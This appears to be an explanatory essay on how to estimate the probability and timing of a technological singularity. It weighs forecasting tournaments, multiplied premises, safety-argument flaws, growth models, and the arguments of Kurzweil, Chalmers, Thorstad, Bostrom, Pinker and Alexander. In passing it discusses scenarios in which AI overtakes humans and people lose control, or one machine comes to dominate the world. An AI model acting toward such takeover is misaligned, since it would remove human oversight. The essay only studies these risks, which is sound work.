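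The evidence Davidson leaves out seems more important. He uses the fact that nobody has built AGI, but not how close anyone has come. With the same number of researchers and computers, his method would give the same probability whether today's systems could barely play draughts or could do most of a programmer's job. He offered it as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence, and much more evidence has appeared since 2021.

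### Multiplying the premises

Another approach is to break the forecast into steps. In a blog post from about 2010, Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen gives a range for each of three:

1. People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years (0.1 to 0.9).
2. If so, those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence (0.1 to 0.9).
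3. If that happens too, the world changes beyond recognition (0.2 to 0.9).

The lowest figures multiply to 0.2 per cent and the highest to just over 70 per cent. Nielsen regards both as extreme and thinks a moderate person would end up between 1 and 50 per cent.

Nielsen excludes probabilities below 0.1 because they would require knowledge that nobody has. He thinks that giving human-level AI a 1 per cent chance within a century would take some deep insight into how human thought works. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. One reader worried that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered that we know quite a lot about Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot if it is orbiting Saturn, because very few spacecraft have gone there and their engineers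 would have noticed the extra weight. That's a good answer, but it means that 0.1 is not a safe minimum for every claim we know little about, and that somebody has to ask what would have to be true for each claim to hold.

The result also depends on the number of steps. Five premises that each have a probability of 0.8, given the ones before, have a 33 per cent chance of all being true. At 0.5 each, the chance is 3 per cent. If a critic splits each premise into two smaller steps and gives every step 0.8, the result falls from 33 to 11 per cent without any new evidence. Splitting a claim into stages tends to bias the result downward because people hesitate to say 0.95 about anything speculative and forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

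A commenter on Nielsen's post made this objection and said he could easily list ten such steps. Nielsen replied that the smaller probabilities must still multiply to a sensible overall probability. If a sceptic assumes that human-level machines exist and adds four conditions for them to operate freely, each with a probability of 0.5, she implies a chance of more than 93 per cent that people would keep the machines contained. Hardly any important technology has been contained for long, so she should conclude that her 0.5s were too low.

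An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by assigning a single probability of 0.8 to a claim that contains several doubtful steps, as Thorstad said of the time of perils. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the probability of only one route to the conclusion. Another reader of Nielsen's post suggested that machines with only human-level intelligence could transform the world if people could copy them as easily as software. In that case the second step isn't necessary, and the probability of a transformation is higher than the product.

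### Asking experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The other 89 were experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or biological threats. Participants answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning to one another, and could earn money by being persuasive.

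The institute gave the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* adds the figures for extinction caused by AI:

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little risk of being embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they expected other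 people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

Bayesians who start from different odds can also fail to agree, but each should treat the other's informed opinion as evidence, and few participants seem to have done that. Some commenters on the announcement gave more practical explanations for the disagreement, such as slow written exchanges and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people.

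The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters in the tournament. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted a large gap between the superforecasters' figures and those of Samotsvety, another forecasting group.

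The wording of a question may matter even more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. A staff member expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between those two groups' estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 questions whose answers had become known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. As individuals, they did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which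 the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but this is weak evidence about who is right about extinction, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. According to a comment on the announcement, the most and least worried forecasters also agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-run indicators, despite their disagreement about 2100.

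Waiting won't settle the matter soon. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts gave it 94 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that slow feedback makes tournaments a poor fit for such questions. Skill at short-range forecasting might carry over to long-range forecasting, but *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on this.

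Forecasts of a date are easy to misreport when they come with a condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent (half of 80), but a careless reporter might give it as 50. She would have to estimate the probability of a singularity, and of a disaster, separately.

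### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists sometimes calculate risks far smaller than any of these. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 when speaking about the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance that physicists have made a mistake somewhere is much greater than that, so the figure alone is not enough to justify ignoring the risk.

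Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true, whereas what we want is

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 10^-9 but has a 10^-3 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10^-4 if it is flawed. The total risk is then about 10^-7, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw (10^-3 × 10^-4). Making the calculation more precise, or lowering its answer to 10^-40, would hardly change the total. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more, because both arguments would have to fail for the higher risk to apply.

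One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument of about 30 steps for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3 per cent.

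That argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected argument put the risk below 10^-12 a year, compared with the original limit of 2 × 10^-9. A flaw in an argument for safety therefore only sometimes means there is danger. It did in 1954, when American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

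The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. It is roughly the probability one would assign if nobody had offered the argument. For a pencil falling to the floor, that probability is practically zero, since no one can think of a way for it to end the world. For a machine more capable than its makers, people disagree about the probability and must again choose a reference class to estimate it.

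Ord and colleagues point out that doubts about an argument should also lower a very high estimate, so the same formula weakens confident forecasts of doom. Suppose a writer has an argument that, if sound, makes disaster 99 per cent likely. She gives it a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 5 per cent. Her overall probability of disaster should be about 80 per cent, which makes survival about twenty times as likely as it would be if the argument were certain to be sound. If the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster falls to 52 per cent. Arguments about what a superintelligence would do have been tested much less than collider physics, and a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw seems low for most of them.

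### Whether policy should use the numbers

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such estimates. Insurers can estimate risks from past cases, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class and no comparable theory. Forecasters therefore have to use personal judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide such reasons.

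The usual reply is that every decision implies a probability. Price defends rough figures on the similar ground that doing nothing is also a choice. Karger, who helped to run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts. Nielsen told a reader that anyone who calls the singularity nonsense is asserting a very low probability, whether or not it is too early to assert one.

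This is true of people who call it nonsense, but a decision alone implies much less. If the homeowner refuses the £500 survey, she acts as though her credence were below 1.25 per cent. It could be 1 per cent or one in a billion, or she may doubt that the surveyor is any good. Likewise, a government that declines to fund AI safety research doesn't necessarily think the risk is negligible. At most, its decision shows which side of a threshold it thinks the probability is on.

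Often that is all a government needs to know, and a range of probabilities may be enough to tell it. A person with an imprecise probability represents her uncertainty by a range (or, more generally, a set) instead of a single number. One option is clearly better than another if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. Suppose that an official can't choose between the tournament's two medians for extinction caused by AI, and so uses everything from 0.38 to 3 per cent. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, she can assess three invented measures like this:

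| Measure | Worth its cost if the risk is above | Result for 0.38% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Research costing $100 million that removes 1% of the risk | 0.01% | Worth it throughout the range |
| Controls costing $1 trillion that remove half of the risk | 2% | Depends on the estimate |
| A halt costing $10 trillion that removes half of the risk | 20% | Not worth it anywhere in the range |

She can fund the research and reject the halt without deciding whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. But she is also uncertain how much a measure would reduce the risk. If the research might remove anything from 0.001 to 1 per cent of the risk, the threshold for funding it could be anywhere from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent, and she can no longer decide whether to fund it from the range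 of risk estimates alone.

She needs a further rule to decide on the controls. She could judge each option by its expected cost at the worst point in the range. At that point, a risk of 3 per cent, doing nothing costs $3 trillion on average and the controls cost $2.5 trillion, including the losses they fail to prevent, so she would adopt them. But this rule lets whoever supplies the highest estimate determine her decision. A more permissive rule would allow either option, which may be honest but gives her no way to choose between them.

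Anyone who uses a range of probabilities also has to defend its ends. Including every probability between 0 and 1 avoids this, but then no evidence, however strong, can narrow the range. Bayes' theorem will change each probability in the set, but the set will still stretch from just above 0 to just below 1. A range of 0.38 to 3 per cent can move in response to evidence, but its ends are only the median forecasts of superforecasters and experts in 2022. About half of the superforecasters gave a figure below the range, and about half of the experts gave one above it.

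## Inferring a singularity from growth and self-improvement

Two well-known arguments try to explain how a singularity would come about, whereas a survey or a reference class can yield a probability without doing so. Kurzweil extrapolates a century of growth in computing power to the point where machines overtake people. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that once machines can design machines, each generation will build a better one. Both arguments depend on growth continuing a very long way, and most of the dispute is over whether it would.

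### Kurzweil's extrapolation

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil charts how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at different dates in the twentieth century. The number grows exponentially through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He gets his date for the Singularity, 2045, by extending the chart:

1. A human brain does about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion people do about 10^26.
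2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
3. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing by then, each year's new machines will do 10^35.
4. That is a billion times as many as all human brains together.

Kurzweil concludes that the intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. But he compares only amounts of computation, so his conclusion follows only if intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. That is much harder to show than the growth of computing power itself.

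Kurzweil also offers a chart of milestones going back to the origin of life, drawn from fifteen lists of important events. He plots how long ago each event happened against how long the next one took to arrive, and the points fall near a straight line that runs towards the present. Theodore Modis, who had gathered many such lists for his own study, criticised Kurzweil's use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). The way milestones are chosen can create the appearance of acceleration. A historian who remembers recent events in more detail might list events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so history seems to speed up towards the present. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have seen history speed up towards 1500.

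In 2002, Modis had also fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new technology takes over whenever an old one flattens, so the overall trend continues. His chart shows four such handovers. If we treat them as four successes in four attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next handover will happen and a 5 in 7 chance that the next two both will. Those odds don't account for the fact that Kurzweil chose computing because it had kept growing. Airliners also got faster for decades, using several kinds of engine, but their speeds stopped rising around 1970.

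Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that fast computers cannot bring about a singularity without software as clever as a brain, and that nobody can write such software without a scientific understanding of how people think. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards this understanding, because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

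Kurzweil replied the same month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that software improves quickly too. On one production-planning problem, computers had become about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with faster processors accounting for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify every connection separately. The first point disproves any claim that software stands still, although it concerns a single problem that happened to improve a great deal. The second is weaker, because a genome guides the brain's development rather than describing the finished brain, and a brain learns much of what it knows after birth.

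Today's leading AI systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Their makers had neither the theory of human thought that Allen considered necessary nor the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil hoped to copy. So Allen seems to have been wrong that the theory had to come first. His complexity brake could still slow further improvements to these systems, whether people or AI attempt them.

### Chalmers's argument from better designers

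Chalmers doesn't rely on a chart. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI of at least human-level intelligence.
2. If there is, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, then within decades there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
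4. So there will be superintelligence within centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a ban, or a lack of interest. The argument is valid, and its timescale is much more conservative than Kurzweil's.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend to produce more intelligent systems. Training a program on more data with faster computers is a better candidate for such a method than ordinary reproduction. Developers have already extended that kind of training many times, whereas parents can't produce a more intelligent child by reproducing more.

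Premise 3 repeats the same step many times, as Good's argument does. For this to work, each machine must improve on its maker, and the gains must stay comparable in size. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. These figures assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale where 10 per cent means something.

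Chalmers therefore proposes a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. To defend it, he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example samples a single point on the curve, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics accept that research sometimes brings increasing returns early on, but doubt that it would keep doing so through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer.

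Chalmers can answer the second objection by replacing intelligence with the ability to design AI, since he allows that his argument could work with another capacity. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. A modern version of the example would do better on the first point, because AI systems now help with AI research, but it would still be evidence about only one stretch of the curve.

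### How little early growth reveals

A simple model shows why one stretch of the curve tells us so little. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows each year at the rate

dI/dt = 0.1 × I^a

The exponent a represents the returns to research effort after accounting for the rising difficulty of further improvements. Suppose when I doubles, each artificial researcher becomes twice as productive and half as expensive to run. The same budget then buys four times as much research, so research output grows as I^2. If the difficulty of adding a unit of intelligence grows as I^0.5, then a is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. If research output grows only in proportion to I and difficulty still grows as I^0.5, a is 0.5.

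| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When a is 1, I grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. When a is below 1, the percentage falls over time, and when a is above 1, it rises so fast that I becomes infinite at a definite date. Economists and mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so growth would have to fall below the curve before year 20, but I might reach the hundreds first.

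At year 5, a quarter of the way to the singularity, the fastest curve is only 14 per cent above the slowest. Suppose a test that year measures I with a typical error of 0.15 and gives 1.78. That result is only about three times as likely if a is 1.5 as if a is 0.5, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 19 on explosive growth should move to about 3 to 19.

By year 10 the gap is easy to see, but this gives us ten years' warning only if we already know that the rate is 0.1. If growth is slowing (a = 0.5) and the rate is 0.133, I also reaches 1.78 in year 5, and until then the slowing curve stays within about 4 per cent of the explosive one. By year 20 the slowing curve has reached 5.4 and the explosive one is infinite. The exponent can also change over time, so even ten years of clear acceleration would not guarantee another ten.

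World population followed a similar pattern. According to Thorstad, it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some economic models treat its growth over much of the century as exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if the pattern continued, the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now about 8.3 billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

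### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

If people can't estimate the exponent from early data, they have to argue about it on other grounds. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence would accelerate for long. His first is that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, which everyone should give a low probability until there is strong evidence for it. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

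One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper objected to starting from a very low prior. Some analyses find that the world economy's growth over thousands of years looks hyperbolic, and the reader did not think it extraordinary to expect such a long pattern to continue. The objection is fair, but population growth no longer follows a hyperbolic pattern, and world economic growth has not kept accelerating in recent decades either. A defender can say that the old pattern depended on richer societies producing more people, and so more inventors, until families chose to have fewer children. AI might restart the process, since a richer economy could build more artificial researchers. This argument makes a return to hyperbolic growth less surprising, but it does not show that one will happen.

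Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

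The same reader replied that research by AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty does. In the model with a = 1.5, for example, each doubling of I takes about 2.8 times as much research as the one before, but the machines do four times as much research a year, so the doublings keep getting faster. The transistor figures suggest this isn't far-fetched. An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the last. If every doubling had also given the industry more than 15 per cent extra research effort at no cost, the doublings would have sped up. Thorstad's evidence shows that difficulty rises, but explosive growth depends on whether research effort rises more.

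Bottlenecks are a better objection to growth without limit. If faster machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if a project takes nine months of thinking and one month to manufacture a test chip, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it from ten months to one. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity also take time, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. Such a bottleneck would limit how fast research can go, although a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one.

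Physical limits also apply to everything that grows. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together makes the chip hotter, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad is surely right that any method of improving AI will eventually meet such limits. But we can't work out from the width of an atom how intelligent a machine can become. If the limit is far above human intelligence, an intelligence explosion could still happen before it reached that limit.

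His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If that holds for intelligence in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

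This is probably Thorstad's strongest objection, and it targets the missing premise in Kurzweil's calculation. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. A player's chess rating rises by 400 points whenever their odds against a given opponent become ten times as good. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating that opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures of intelligence that grow exponentially, but they can often do so by changing the scale.

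### What Bostrom infers from Moore's law

Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence grows as "optimization power", the skilled design effort that people and machines apply, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential (a = 1). Bostrom gets his 18-month explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence (I) rises, in proportion to 1/I, which makes a equal to 2.

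Bostrom offers several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. After the first computer emulation of a human brain, engineers could quickly simplify it, give it better hardware, or copy other brains. A system that had learned from a small database could then absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such developments plausible but sees no reason to think that they would make a machine superintelligent. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only limited abilities from it. No human has read all of it, however. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that machines might begin to improve themselves rapidly once they could reason well enough in general. Thorstad says that these suggestions merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion is possible.

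The assumption that recalcitrance falls comes from Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom supposes that computer systems have doubled in capability every 18 months while design effort has stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that design effort grew, because a doubling came to require eighteen times as much research as it once had, and that intelligence didn't double whenever hardware did.

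The first reply is weaker than he thinks, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort needed for one more unit, not for one more doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million times, so each additional transistor took roughly 1/165,000 as much research at the end as at the beginning. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, correcting Bostrom's figures would lower a from 2 to about 1.8, which would still produce explosive growth.

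The second reply matters most. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, one more unit of intelligence became eighteen times harder to produce over the period, and *a* falls below 1. So the same history of chip-making can support either an explosion or slowing growth, depending on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics doubt that intelligence has such a scale. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that making a dog think faster would not enable it to play chess. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability at it. A machine could become much better at most things without becoming much better at designing its successor, and Good's argument would then not apply.

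The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) made a similar case in September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, after the blogger challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined but set out his arguments. He first objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, then to clever ones, and finally to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

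Alexander replied in his own open letter. His argument requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that one of them will eventually surpass humans. He cites research that found a single factor behind about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists have found similar common factors in humans, rats and other animals. He also recalls a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not one thing. A snake is longer but thinner than a person, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

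Alexander can also cite the way earlier models improved. In the 2022 exchange *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson writes that Pinker was among those more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander was more struck by its abilities. GPT-3 had failed to add one trophy to two, and Alexander says Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect this just below the human level.

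That convincingly answers anyone who expects AI to stop at about our level. The finding that one common factor explains 80 per cent of the variation in test scores is less decisive. Developers have usually given newer models both more data and more computing power, which would raise scores on most tests together even if the tests did not measure one underlying ability. The factor also leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the ability to design better AI could depend heavily on that fifth.

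Even if the common factor is real, it only ranks systems. An intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast intelligence grows, and measuring that requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, argues that nobody has justified such a scale. It quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that scale, multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount of intelligence, much as Thorstad says. Altman also claimed that each equal step is worth far more to society than the one before, so he and Thorstad could agree about how intelligence grows with resources and still disagree about what that growth means.

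But changing the scale does not remove every difference. If we plot the logarithm of I in the growth model, exponential growth becomes a straight line, but the curve with a = 1.5 still goes to infinity in year 20. Defenders can also avoid the problem by measuring something else. The reader of the *Summary* who answered Thorstad thought the best version of the argument concerns how quickly AI lowers the price of a year of a researcher's work. If AI systems did a thousand times as much useful research as people do, it would hardly matter whether anyone could measure their intelligence.

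Pinker's point about experiments applies to this version too. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the people or machines who designed it. This is Thorstad's bottleneck, and it would limit machines more in medicine than in mathematics or programming, where they can check many results without waiting for real-world trials. In November, Pinker (2026) replied to Alexander at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Hollis Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. That is a good reply to people who think enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, but Alexander does not need to assume this.

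### Passing humans without an explosion

Alexander's argument is more modest than Good's or Chalmers's, because machines could pass us at any value of a. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose control of events once I reaches 3. In the growth model this happens after about 8 years if a is 1.5, 11 years if it is 1, and 15 years if it is 0.5. One reader of the *Summary* made a related point against Thorstad, asking why growth has to be "sustained" if humans stop being the most intelligent agents after a few days of it. The reply was that a short burst might resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a point beyond which nobody could see.

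They disagree about how far ahead of us a machine must be before our fate depends on it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for an AI catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, but thinks that case is harder to make. Slower growth gives rival projects time to compete, so one machine is less likely to dominate the world, and it gives people time to learn and respond. Less powerful machines might be unable to destroy humanity. A more distant danger is also harder to prepare for, because today's safety research may not apply to future systems.

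These are mostly reasons to lower the probability of disaster if machines overtake us, not the probability that machines will overtake us. In the model, I reaches 3 about six years later with slowing growth than with explosive growth. How much safer that makes people depends on what they would do with the extra time.

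## What observations would count for or against a singularity

If several years of early growth can fit both an explosion and a slowdown, it's fair to ask whether any observation could settle the matter. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. For example, a black swan would contradict "all swans are white." But no observation can contradict a claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when, because no search can cover every place and time.

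No observation could disprove the claim "There will be a singularity someday," although watching one happen would prove it true. If none has happened by 2100, or even by 3100, a believer can say that it is still to come. Adding a date and a definition makes the claim possible to disprove. Vinge, for example, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, so people can check his forecast in 2031.

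Most forecasts of a singularity are probabilities, and an event that someone thought 60 per cent likely can fail to happen without contradicting them. Bayes' theorem suits such forecasts better than Popper's falsification test, because it only requires comparing how likely an observation is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose someone gives a singularity this century a credence of 2 per cent, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, and her credence to about 7.5 per cent. If she looks for the sign and doesn't find it, her credence should fall, but how far depends on how common the sign is:

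| Chance of the sign if a singularity is coming | Chance of the sign if not | Credence if she sees it | Credence if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 1% | 7.5% | 1.9% |

An observation can't support a hypothesis unless its absence would count at least slightly against it.

Uneventful years also count against a singularity but, as with Davidson's estimates, mainly for people who expected one soon. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance, spread evenly over the next 50 years, should lower that to 37.5 per cent after 20 uneventful years. If she expects it only "someday" and spreads the same 50 per cent over 10,000 years, those 20 years should lower it by only about a twentieth of a percentage point.

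### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. He defines it as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his model, whether better computers can bring this about depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, especially labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, firms shift so strongly towards computers as they get cheaper that computers take over a growing share of production, and the whole economy grows faster. If it is below one, the slow-growing inputs limit overall growth, and even very cheap computing eventually makes little difference.

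Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, information technology that improves by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off his chart after about 70 years. Wages soared as well, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital. He then compared what such a model predicts with American data up to about 2015:

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
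|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
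| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Rising, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity growth that statisticians miss in computing appears in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Even the positive results suggest that a singularity is a long way off. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. Nordhaus calculated that this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, if that share kept rising at its recent rate. Information technology's share would take more than a century to get that high. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the version he published in 2021 also found no singularity before 2100.

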